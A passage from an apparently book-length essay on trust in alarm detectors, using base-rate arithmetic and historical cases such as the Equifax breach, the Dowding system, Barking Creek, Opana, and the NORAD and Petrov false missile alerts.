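### What experience teaches

Operators outside the laboratory get no such flash. They usually discover false alarms by investigating them, but no alert leads them to the misses.

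Suppose a detector catches ten intrusions a year and misses ten, and only one of the missed intrusions is ever discovered. Its operators will think it caught ten out of eleven, or 91%, when the true figure is 50%. They will have a much better idea of its false alarms, because they dealt with them. If they raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, they will see the reduction but few of the additional misses. The detector will seem to have improved, and they will probably trust it more. In the equation above, P depends on the performance operators observe, so their trust can settle at the wrong level however long they work with the detector.

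Trust also affects how much operators observe. Lee and See point out that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even when faults occur. Distrust can also sustain itself, because someone who never switches on an automatic controller never finds out that it has improved. A detector's alerts arrive whether or not anyone acts on them, but an analyst who closes them unread still doesn't learn which ones were real. Alarm fatigue, the slower responses that follow many false alarms, can therefore outlast the fault that caused it.

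### Two silent consoles

Two hypothetical operators guard similar sites with identical consoles. Each site faces about one threat a year. One console is connected to a detector that catches 99% of threats and almost never raises a false alarm, while the other is disconnected. If both operators see only an empty screen for a month, they have little evidence of which console they have.

They can learn very little from the silence. If a working detector raises λ alerts a day on average, at random and independent times, the chance that it stays silent for t days is e^(−λt). A disconnected console is always silent, so t days of silence multiply the odds of disconnection by e^(λt). With one alert a year, a silent month multiplies the odds by only 1.09. The detector in the worked example raises about 1,020 alerts a day, so ten minutes of silence would multiply the odds by about 1,200.

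False alarms do harm, but they also show that a detector is switched on. The fewer a detector produces, the longer its failure can go unnoticed. An operator whose console is disconnected might even trust it more than another operator trusts a working one, because the disconnected console never raises a false alarm.

A test quickly distinguishes the two consoles. Suppose each operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the console is disconnected, and then plants a harmless event that a working detector would flag 99% of the time. If no alert comes, the chance of disconnection rises to about 50%, and a second independent test with no alert raises it to 99%. A connection light is less useful, since the detection rule can be broken even when the link works.

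### Equifax

Equifax, one of the three largest American credit reporting companies, had something close to the disconnected console. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a device that Equifax had installed to inspect its network traffic for attacks. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic token that authenticates a system, to inspect encrypted traffic. The certificate expired, nobody replaced it, and encrypted traffic went through uninspected.

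On 13 May 2017 attackers entered Equifax's network through a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. They used encrypted connections and ran about 9,000 database queries. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), they reached 48 databases unrelated to the website and found unencrypted personal data 265 times. On 29 July an administrator making routine checks found the expired certificate and replaced it. Once inspection restarted, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. The attack had lasted 76 days and exposed the records of at least 145.5 million people.

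The official reports disagree about how long the device had been inactive. GAO puts the expiry about ten months before the breach, around July 2016. The House committee says the device had been inactive for 19 months. IT World Canada's *Congress report* quotes a committee passage that counts those months back from the discovery of the breach, which gives a date around the end of 2015. The different end points explain only part of the gap, because GAO's date is only about twelve and a half months before the discovery. GAO drew on documents and interviews from Equifax and its security consultant. Equifax said it disagreed with many of the committee's factual findings (SiliconANGLE, 2018). On either account, nobody had noticed that the inspection stopped long before the attackers arrived.

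Equifax had also relied on silence in March, before the data theft began. About a week after a public warning about a flaw in common web software, the company scanned its network for the flaw. The scan failed to find it on the dispute website, where the attackers later used it. Staff could take either silence as reassurance without great faith in the technology, as long as they had no particular reason to check.

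### Trust in the people around the detector

The traffic inspector at Equifax stopped working because nobody had renewed its certificate. The House committee counted more than 300 expired certificates at the company, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. An operator who trusts such a device also trusts whoever renews its certificates, and often doesn't know who that is.

Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argue that commanders need to trust an AI system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and also the organisation around it. They consider trust in the organisation the hardest part and arguably the most important. At Equifax, the purpose was sound and the trouble began with the inputs, because the device could not read the encrypted traffic, but only the organisation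 could have fixed that. Balis and O'Neill draw on published research, interviews and earlier work by QinetiQ, a defence technology company with a commercial interest in military use of AI, but they don't measure trust. Their point about organisations is plausible, but they haven't shown how much trust in the organisation matters compared with the detector's reliability.

Some experimental evidence suggests that other people affect trust in a detector. Lee and See describe a study by Bliss and colleagues in which rumours that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the usual slowing of responses. Colleagues can similarly make an operator's trust more accurate if they have seen the detector fail, or less accurate if they have only seen it stay quiet.

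People may also delegate differently when they think they are handing control to another person. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump. An automatic controller always took over, but some participants believed it was another operator. Trust was a stronger predictor of handing over control among participants who knew it was a machine. The researchers suggest that people feel responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a colleague. If so, putting more people between the sensor and the decision, as Britain's air defences did in 1940, gives more people a chance to catch errors but may also lead each of them to check less carefully, because someone else is also responsible.

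## How the Dowding system combined radar, central plotting and human judgement

In 1940, a report of German aircraft passed through about ten people on its way from a radar screen to a British fighter pilot. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, head of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, had organised these people into what historians now call the Dowding system. Radar stations and spotters telephoned in reports, staff combined them on large maps, and controllers used the maps to guide fighters to the enemy.

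The central plot, a single shared picture built from many reports, was older than radar. During the First World War, Edward Ashmore, who organised London's air defences, had spotters telephone their reports to a room at Horse Guards. Staff there moved wooden blocks around a map and relayed the picture to 25 regional control rooms. Ashmore's system gave little warning, and the listening devices that the RAF later tried often detected aircraft only five miles away. Bombers could be overhead before the fighters had climbed to meet them.

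### One raid, from radar to pilot

Radar provided the missing warning. Dowding's official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (1946), describes Chain Home, a line of coastal radar stations about 30 miles apart. They detected aircraft at about 80 miles on average and at nearly 200 in the best conditions. A bomber flying at 180 miles an hour takes 27 minutes to cover 80 miles.

Suppose a raid sets out from northern France towards Kent. A Chain Home station sends out radio pulses, and the aircraft reflect some of the energy back. The set shows each echo as a bump on a line across a screen, and the operator reads the range from the bump's position, because

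range = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The delay of a radar echo gives the aircraft's range, and an echo from 80 miles away arrives a little under a thousandth of a second after the pulse is sent. The operator finds the bearing by turning a dial until the echo fades. The station's staff convert range and bearing into a map reference and telephone it to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory.

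There a plotter puts a coloured counter on the map. The sector clock on the wall has coloured five-minute segments, and the plotter uses the colour the minute hand is pointing to, so anyone looking at the map can see how old each report is. Their age matters because the bomber moves 15 miles in five minutes.

The counters for one raid rarely form a neat line because each station has its own errors. A station that reads bearings 3° too high will place a raid 80 miles away about four miles from its true position, and a neighbouring station that reads too low will place the same raid on the other side. *The 75th Anniversary of the Battle of Britain*, an article from RAFFCA, an association of fighter control officers, calls the raw radar information unusable.

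Filtering made the radar data usable. Staff watched the counters accumulate, decided which ones described the same formation, and placed a wooden block among them showing a track number, the estimated number of aircraft and their height. Every room in the system then used that track number. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the method came from a group that radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt set up in 1937 at the Bawdsey radar research station and that worked closely with the RAF.

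The filter room then telephoned the track to the group headquarters responsible for that part of the country. In the south-east this was 11 Group, at Uxbridge, where plotters rebuilt that part of the map. Their blocks showed the track number, the height, the number of aircraft, whether the aircraft were hostile and, by colour, the age of the report. The blocks did not show how far apart the original counters had been, so the commander could not see when two stations had disagreed about a position.

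From a gallery above the table, the commander could also see a board listing which squadrons were ready. Pilots at "Readiness" could be airborne in five minutes. The commander chose a squadron and telephoned its sector, the lowest level of the system. There, a controller with a map of a smaller area spoke to the pilots by radio. A controller at Biggin Hill might tell 72 Squadron to fly due east at 20,000 feet because its "customers" (enemy aircraft) were over Maidstone.

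### Observers and direction finding

Chain Home faced out to sea, so it could not track raids once they crossed the coast. Inland, the system depended on the Observer Corps, civilian volunteers who watched and listened from posts across the country and reported to their own centres, which combined the reports before passing them on. The controller also had to know where the British fighters were. Direction-finding stations took bearings on the fighters' radio transmissions, and the bearings from three stations crossed at the fighters' position. A device called pip-squeak, widely available from early 1940, made each fighter's radio transmit for this purpose.

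| Source | What it covered | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chain Home | Aircraft approaching over the sea | Blind below 1,000 feet; no coverage inland |
| Chain Home Low, a smaller radar | Low-flying aircraft over the sea, to about 30 miles | Unreliable heights |
| Observer Corps | Aircraft over land | Only rough "sound plots" at night or above cloud |
| Direction finding | British fighters that were transmitting | No information about enemy aircraft |

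These sources mostly covered different places or different aircraft, so their reports could rarely be checked against each other. Dowding notes that only observers could track a raid once it had crossed the coast. When radar and observers did report the same aircraft, they sometimes contradicted each other, and someone had to decide which to believe.

### People did the detecting

Chain Home was a sensor, not an automated detector. It displayed echoes but had no rule for deciding which ones mattered, and it never raised an alert. The operator decided whether a bump on the screen was an aircraft, so the detection threshold depended on that person's training and alertness. Filtering also relied on human judgement.

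This limits what we can learn from the Dowding system about supervising automated detectors. Filter-room staff who doubted a plot could telephone the station and ask for an update on that track, and a person there would look again. The staff were trusting colleagues as much as equipment, and the pasteurisation experiment described earlier suggests that people may delegate to colleagues and to machines for different reasons. The system is better evidence of how an organisation can combine uncertain reports than of how operators respond to software.

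### What the interception rates measure

Before radar, fighters usually patrolled and hoped to meet the enemy. Pilots considered it excellent if 30% to 50% of sorties succeeded. With the Dowding system, the interception rate was routinely 75% in early operations and averaged around 90% during the Battle of Britain, reaching 100% for some raids.

These figures appear to come from the Air Ministry's *The Battle of Britain*, a popular account that the government published during the war, when it had good reason to advertise success. In his despatch, printed in *The London Gazette* (1946), Dowding objected to a published claim that his forces had ended the battle stronger than they began it. He thought such claims encouraged complacency, even when meant for "popular consumption".

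Trials before the war make the improvement plausible. When the RAF staged mock raids on London in 1934, 70% of the bombers arrived without seeing a fighter, even though the organisers had told the defenders where the bombers would be. In 1936, experiments at Biggin Hill tested whether controllers on the ground could direct fighters to a target. By the end of the year, more than 90% of interceptions succeeded if the controllers knew the bombers' height and it stayed constant. The success rate fell to about 60% if the bombers changed height or the fighters arrived below them.

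An interception rate is the share of fighter sorties that found the enemy, so it is closer to a detector's predictive value than to its hit rate. A raid that no fighter went up to meet doesn't lower it. The rate also depends on the weather, which was unusually good in the summer of 1940, and German bombers mostly came when they could see their targets. The system did much worse at night. Sholto Douglas, Dowding's successor, wrote in a report in The London Gazette that the plots had been accurate enough for interceptions by day but not at night, when a controller had to bring a fighter within about three miles of a bomber before the fighter's own radar could detect it.

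The interception rate does not measure how much pilots trusted their controllers. A pilot who thought the controller was wrong but flew the course anyway and met the enemy raised the rate as much as one who believed the controller. The rate also fell when a pilot who trusted the controller lost the bombers in cloud.

### What trust in the system rested on

Pilots and commanders had several reasons to follow the system, and only some of them were evidence that it worked.

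In August 1939 Bomber Command made mock attacks with aircraft returning from flights over France. The staff of 11 Group reported that the radar information and plotting had been "consistently first-rate", and Dowding wrote that the defenders normally tracked and intercepted daylight raids with ease. The exercises were good evidence because the organisers knew that the bombers were coming and could count the ones the system missed. However, the RAF's own bombers were probably easier opponents than an enemy trying to avoid detection.

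Dowding had also seen the equipment fail. During an early test, he was watching the radar display for the attackers when he heard them pass overhead. In wartime, misses were just as obvious, because raids that got through dropped bombs. Pilots also learned quickly whether the enemy was where the controller had sent them. The people using the system therefore had a much better chance of calibrating their trust than the security analysts described earlier, who may never learn of an intrusion they missed.

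Pilots also had reasons to follow directions that had less to do with accuracy. They tended to ignore instructions from people who worked at desks, so the RAF usually chose former pilots to run the sectors. This probably made pilots more willing to follow directions, and a controller who had flown would give more practical ones, though flying experience could not correct a bad bearing from a radar station. Pilots were also under orders to follow the operations rooms and not hunt for targets on their own. Dowding and two of his scientific advisers, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, told them this in person.

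### Overload and the single filter room

The filter room was the most criticised part of the system. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) lists supervision of the filter room among the tasks of the scientists who worked at Fighter Command from September 1939. In a report dated 11 January 1940, one scientist, E. C. Williams, concluded that a room meant for combining radar reports had become much more complicated. Williams found that too much control took place there and that its work was of "appallingly low standards". The room performed well enough that summer that historians are unsure whether the report was too harsh or the staff had fixed the problems.

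Several times, filter room staff received so many reports that they asked some radar stations to stop sending them. Stations later reported several formations as a single plot, which reduced the load but gave the filter room less detail about the raid. Neither measure seems to have done much harm, probably because neighbouring stations covered some of the same sea.

Critics in the RAF and the Air Ministry wanted each group to do its own filtering. This would have divided the work and removed the danger that one failure at Bentley Priory could blind the whole country. But a raid near the boundary between two groups might have been counted twice, once on each group's map, and a single room could more easily sort this out. Dowding refused, and rejected another request on 27 September 1940. Four days later the Air Staff overruled him, although he delayed the change until all his fighters carried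 a new identification device.

Some defenders were outside the system. Dowding complained about anti-aircraft guns belonging to mobile army units, whose positions he often didn't know and which were not always on the telephone network. His staff could not warn the gun crews about approaching raiders or tell them that British aircraft were nearby.

### Barking Creek

On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain entered the war, the system sent British fighters to attack each other.

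A Chain Home station could pick up echoes from aircraft behind it as well as in front. Equipment at the station was supposed to remove the echoes from behind, but it failed that morning. An aircraft 20 miles inland flying towards the coast could therefore look like one 20 miles out to sea flying towards England. At 6:15 a.m. the system reported unidentified aircraft approaching the Essex coast at high altitude.

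11 Group ordered up six Hurricane fighters from 56 Squadron at North Weald. The sector controller sent 14, and two more pilots took off in reserve aircraft and followed at a distance without the others knowing. Other squadrons took off, including 74 Squadron, which flew Spitfires. A faulty radar station could have misplaced the echo from each additional British aircraft.

None of the pilots had fought before, and few had ever seen a German aircraft. Radio contact with the ground was poor, and many aircraft had no identification device. Three Spitfires of 74 Squadron came upon the Hurricanes, and two of them opened fire, shooting down two Hurricanes and killing Pilot Officer Montague Hulton-Harrop. The commander of another Hurricane squadron recognised the attackers as British and told his own pilots not to shoot back, which probably saved lives.

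The original error was a false alarm, and every layer had passed it on. Staff in the map rooms could check where a track was and how old it was, but they could not reliably tell whose aircraft had produced it. Their maps agreed because they all came from the same reports, so the agreement did not confirm the alarm. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several layers fail together. Observers on the ground could not have reliably corrected the error, because they had trouble telling British fighters from German ones at high altitude.

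The pilots could see the other aircraft, which gave them evidence independent of the radar. But they had taken off expecting Germans, and this affected how they interpreted what they saw. The flight's leader, Adolph Malan, allegedly gave the order to attack and later claimed to have called it off at the last moment, but neither of the pilots who fired heard such a call. A court martial cleared both, but its transcript has never been released, so it is hard to say more about their decision. The incident had revealed a gap that pip-squeak sets and identification devices addressed in 1940 by showing controllers which aircraft were their own.

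### Opana

On 7 December 1941 an American radar station detected the Japanese aircraft heading for Pearl Harbor, the naval base in Hawaii, almost an hour before they attacked. The station, at Opana on the northern tip of Oahu, had been operating for about two weeks and normally ran from 4 to 7 a.m. Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were alone there that Sunday, and they kept the radar on after 7 because the truck to take them to breakfast was late and Elliott was still learning to use the equipment.

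At 7:02 an echo appeared at a range of 136 miles. According to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, it was the largest Lockard had ever seen, so large that he first suspected a fault in the equipment. He checked the set, found nothing wrong and concluded that the echo was "a flight of some sort".

The two men remembered the next few minutes differently. In the Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, Elliott says he wanted to report the aircraft, but Lockard at first objected because their shift was over, and seven or eight minutes passed before they telephoned. Lockard recalled calling when the aircraft were 132 miles away. The aircraft covered about 115 miles in roughly 40 minutes, so they would have flown those first four miles in less than two minutes. Both men were testifying years later, and Elliott admitted that on one point he couldn't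 separate his memory from the publicity.

Elliott first tried the direct line to the information centre at Fort Shafter, where plotters were supposed to mark the reports on a central map. Nobody answered, because the plotters had gone to breakfast at 7. He then reached the switchboard operator, who left his post to look for someone and found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot and the only officer in the building. Lockard told Tyler the flight's direction, distance and apparent size.

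In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, given within weeks, Tyler recalled hearing that there was a large number of aircraft, thinking for a moment and replying, "Well, don't worry about it." Lockard remembered the answer as "O. K." or something similar, and Elliott remembered Lockard telling him that they were to forget it. In all three accounts, Tyler did nothing with the report.

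He thought the aircraft were probably American B-17 bombers. On his way to work he had heard a radio station broadcasting before dawn, and he assumed bombers were flying in from the mainland, because their crews could steer by the signal. B-17s were in fact due that morning. Echoes also usually came from friendly aircraft. Lockard's crew regularly tracked patrols, practice flights and a passenger flying boat, and nobody at Opana had ever tracked an attack.

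Tyler's guess therefore fitted the base rate. To test it, he needed to know where the B-17s were, and they were well to the east of the aircraft Opana was tracking. Liaison officers from the Navy and the bomber command could have told him. The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist* explains that the centre was supposed to have these officers so that its staff would always know where American aircraft were and could filter them out. Bergquist, who was training the centre's officers, had learned the method at an American school that taught a system based on British experience. He had asked for the liaison officers at a meeting on 24 November. One general's stock answer was that they "couldn't be spared".

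No one had prepared Tyler to make the decision, either. He told the Roberts Commission that he had very little idea of his duties and had seen the plotting board in operation only once. Bergquist had sent him mainly to learn and assumed that an officer in difficulty would telephone him, but could not remember ever having said so. A naval inquiry cleared Tyler in 1942. Much later he said, "I did all I could that morning," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Kermit A. Tyler dies at 96* (2010).

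A different answer from Tyler might not have changed much. He put the call at about 7:20, and the attack began around 7:55. He testified that no fighters were standing by, so the Army would have had about 35 minutes to find pilots and get them into the air. British squadrons at Readiness needed five minutes to take off. Even so, a warning could have given the ships' crews and the anti-aircraft gunners time to reach their posts.

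The radar record was still valuable after the attack because it showed that the aircraft had come from the north. Some American aircraft searched to the south for the Japanese carriers. Lockard and Elliott had taken the log back to camp to show off how far away they had detected the flight, and they gave it to their platoon commander. Elliott told the Joint Committee that nobody outside his own camp asked him that day what he had seen. Tyler, who also knew about the plots, first told the Roberts Commission that he hadn't passed them on to anyone because it hadn't occurred to him in the confusion. Later in the same testimony he said he believed he had reported them to Bergquist or another major, but warned that he might be wrong.

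Bergquist told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that he "just had to snap my fingers" to get the missing staff after the attack. The liaison officers arrived within a day or two, and he thought the centre was working properly in about a week.

### Computers take over the plotting

In 1958 the United States began operating SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which used computers to do the plotting. Radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to direction centres, each with an enormous digital computer that did much of what the filter room's staff had done by hand. It combined reports from different radars, followed each aircraft as a numbered track, and displayed the tracks on screens. It also calculated the courses that interceptors should fly.

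People still had to identify the aircraft. Operators compared tracks with flight plans to find out which were expected, a check that Tyler had no means of making. When the computer could not follow a track reliably, they helped it by pointing a light gun at the screen to select a blip. Other officers assigned fighters or missiles to targets, and commanders decided whether to attack. The filterers at Bentley Priory had seen the scattered counters behind every block they placed on the map, but an identification officer at a SAGE console usually started from a track that the computer had already assembled. The officer had to judge both whether the aircraft was a threat and whether the track was correct.

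## Whether more layers justify more trust

An officer at a SAGE console had several radars, a computer that merged their reports, and flight plans to check the tracks against. It seems natural that such an officer could trust the picture more than someone watching a single radar. Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Different sensors catch each other's errors.
2. A central plot reconciles their reports.
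3. Trained people discard whatever is still false.
4. The picture is therefore more reliable than any single source.
5. Operators will therefore trust the picture to the right degree.

Steps 1 to 4 are about how well the system works, while step 5 is about the operator's attitude towards it.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of threats and falsely flag 1% of harmless events, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. The benefit of having both depends on the rule for combining them.

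If either detector can raise the alarm, a threat escapes only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But a harmless event causes a false alarm if either detector flags it, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%.

If both detectors must agree, a harmless event causes an alarm only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. But a threat now escapes if either detector misses it, so the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A system in which a reviewer must confirm each alert before anyone acts also requires agreement, which is why the reviewer in the earlier worked example stopped most false alarms but missed some threats.

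Independence is a strong assumption. Two detectors may share a power supply, a piece of software or a blind spot. Suppose a fifth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both at once. Then both miss 2% of threats for the shared reason, and their remaining misses (8% each) coincide only by chance. With either detector able to raise the alarm, the pair misses

0.02 + 0.08² ≈ 2.6%

of threats instead of 1%. Adding a third detector with the same weakness reduces this only to about 2.05%, and no number of further ones can bring it below 2%.

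Shared causes are even more harmful when a rule requires both detectors to agree. If a fifth of each detector's false alarms are shared, both flag 0.002 + 0.008² ≈ 0.21% of harmless events, about 20 times the rate for independent detectors. The table applies these figures to the earlier network, with 20 threats in 1,000,000 events a day.

| Who can raise the alarm | Threats missed | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
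|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Either of two, errors independent | 1% | 19,900 | 0.1% |
| Either of two, a fifth of errors shared | 2.6% | 17,900 | 0.1% |
| Both together, errors independent | 19% | 100 | 14% |
| Both together, a fifth of errors shared | 17% | 2,100 | 0.8% |

An organisation can seldom tell from its own records whether its detectors are independent. To have 20 to 1 evidence that the pair misses 1% of threats rather than 2.6%, it would need about 180 known threats in a row, each caught by at least one detector. The research centre at Illinois had 11 successful attacks in four years. Engineers can learn more by examining what the detectors have in common, but they will find only the shared causes of failure they think to look for.

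### Two kinds of sensor

The designers of the American missile-warning system sought independence by using two physical effects. Satellites detect infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes this as an important cross-check on ambiguous data. Some natural events look like a launch in infrared but give no radar echo of a missile. A radar can also be wrong on its own, as in October 1979, when one misidentified part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a missile launch.

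Waiting for the second sensor takes time. A land-based missile fired from the Soviet Union would have arrived in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine could have arrived sooner. The satellites should have detected either shortly after launch. Radars on the American coasts would have detected submarine missiles within minutes, and the radars watching for land-based missiles would have detected those several minutes later.

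The Americans required more evidence and more senior people for more serious steps. One ambiguous signal was enough to start a conference between the duty officers at four command posts. These were NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that analysed the warning data; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; a command centre in the Pentagon; and its backup in Maryland.

Hart and Goldwater's figures show how much this filtered out. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the posts held 3,850 conferences of the lowest kind. Only 147 of these were about possible threats to North America. Four alerts reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. The highest-level conference, which would have included the president, had never met.

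### November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Output from an attack simulation, running on NORAD's computers as part of a test, had reached the live displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to the declassified documents, reports that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

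The computers automatically sent the false warning to other command centres. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that its appearance at more than one site made it look like more than a local glitch. But the displays agreed because they all received the same false data, much as the map rooms had agreed before the Barking Creek shootings.

SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine missiles, rather than through NORAD. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described what happened next in a memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to the national security adviser (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Officials at both posts noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were working normally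 and had detected none. The satellites were also working and had reported no launches that matched the display.

According to Brown, the officers judged the alert false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time from when the test data appeared to NORAD's assessment at eight minutes, so the two figures may cover different intervals. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president.

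The two-sensor design worked only because some officers could see the sensor data directly. Suppose two independent sensors must agree and together falsely flag 0.01% of harmless events, while the software behind the central plot creates a false threat in another 0.1%. Operators who see only the plot would face a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%, 11 times the sensors' rate. Adding a third sensor would not reduce the software's errors.

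NORAD had recognised the risk of testing software on the live system. It had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds, according to briefers quoted in the National Security Archive's guide. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the Air Force installed a separate $16 million test facility after the alert.

### June 1980

NORAD's own picture was correct on 3 June 1980, but the messages it sent to the other command posts were wrong.

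NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines were open. The messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. That night a faulty circuit in a communications device began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more.

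SAC's staff called NORAD, where nobody had seen any sign of a launch. NORAD's officers had no display of their outgoing messages, so they couldn't see what SAC was seeing. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. SAC's display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Later the display showed land-based missiles, and some time after that the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

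Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. This time the disagreement between displays was useful evidence of a fault, although their agreement in November had been misleading.

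The direct sensor feeds were again valuable, but they did not include every sensor. Data from the radars that tracked land-based missiles went only to NORAD, which analysed them and passed on the results. If NORAD had analysed those data incorrectly, officers elsewhere could have checked its results against the satellite data but not against the raw radar data.

NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by running its equipment in the same configuration. On 6 June the false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that this alert did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, but GAO's report lists it as one.

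Investigators blamed the faulty 46-cent circuit, but GAO also blamed NORAD's procedures and the lack of software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD added those checks and a display of what it was sending. It also changed the line-test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's message first. This moved SAC closer to requiring both sources to agree, which reduces false alerts but increases the risk of alerting the bombers too late.

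### Petrov's decision

The sensors themselves were right in both American cases. In the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, a sensor was wrong.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. Shortly after midnight, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. It was a tense time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). Petrov decided the warning was false.

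The likely cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, the sun and the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana were in line when the alarm went off, so high clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Soviet designers had chosen a very shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted light, but light reflected from such high clouds would have passed through much less air. As different clouds reflected sunlight, the system reported more launches.

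Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected an American attack to involve a huge number of missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also said he had never been certain.

The fact that the radars detected nothing was weaker evidence against an attack than it may seem, because they could see missiles only after they rose above the horizon. This gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. The radars would also have shown nothing in the first minutes after a real launch.

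The small number of missiles was stronger evidence, but only if Petrov was right about American strategy. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, and that half of all system faults would produce so few. Seeing only five would then multiply the odds of a fault rather than an attack by 50. If one real attack in four would begin that way, the odds would only double.

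This reasoning would have misled American officers in November 1979, because the test scenario simulated the kind of mass attack that Petrov thought plausible. They couldn't reject the warning for looking odd, so they had to rely on the direct sensor data. In June 1980 they had both kinds of evidence, since the sensors detected no missiles and the random twos made little sense. Training can help people recognise a false warning, but they still need evidence that distinguishes it from a real one.

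It is unclear how much depended on Petrov. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors. Forden and colleagues think the computer may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that people there were calling him for information. Several levels of command stood between him and any decision to retaliate. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to strike back after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, so confirming the alarm probably would not have started a war by itself. But Petrov did not know what his superiors would do, and he could have avoided responsibility by passing the warning on as real.

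The following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle. Sunlight could blind one satellite or cause a false reading, but it probably couldn't do this to both at once. Later officers therefore had better evidence than Petrov had.

### Several people on the same watch

Adding people also adds layers, and their errors combine much as sensor errors do. But people may work less hard when they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing.

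Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 90% of a detector's mistakes. Two reviewers who work just as hard and make independent errors catch 99%. If each relaxes a little and catches only 80%, together they still catch 96%. Loafing alone would cancel the benefit of a second reviewer only if each reviewer's rate fell to about 68%.

Two reviewers often see the same screen and have had the same training, so they tend to overlook the same things. If each catches 80% of the detector's mistakes and half of their misses are shared, the pair misses 0.1 + 0.1² = 11% and catches 89%, slightly less than one person working alone. Modest loafing and modest overlap can therefore together cancel the benefit of the second reviewer, even though neither would alone.

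The size of the effect in real control rooms has to be measured, and it probably varies with how people divide the work. The pasteurisation experiment described earlier is only indirect evidence, because it measured who ran a pump, not how carefully anyone checked it. A manager can reduce the overlap by giving the second reviewer different evidence, and can discourage loafing by having each reviewer record a verdict before seeing the other's.

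Loafing does not seem to have affected the American command posts in June 1980. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that staff at the posts recognised the error within two or three minutes. They had more difficulty ending the alert together. Although all the posts believed the data were false, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

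The procedures for a conference at that level included preparing an airborne command post in the Pacific for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. Everyone involved had judged the warning correctly, but the procedures for sharing that judgement set off a further military response.

Hart and Goldwater also worried about whether officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived in the middle of false data. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the posts had identified the error. People rejected the false warnings in these alerts, but no real attack came, so nobody knows how many true warnings the same people would have rejected.

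### When a safeguard adds a danger

Brown told Carter that the human safeguards "will catch all false-alerts" no matter what caused them. Hart and Goldwater were almost as reassuring, writing that in a real sense "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machines' errors before anyone did anything irreversible.

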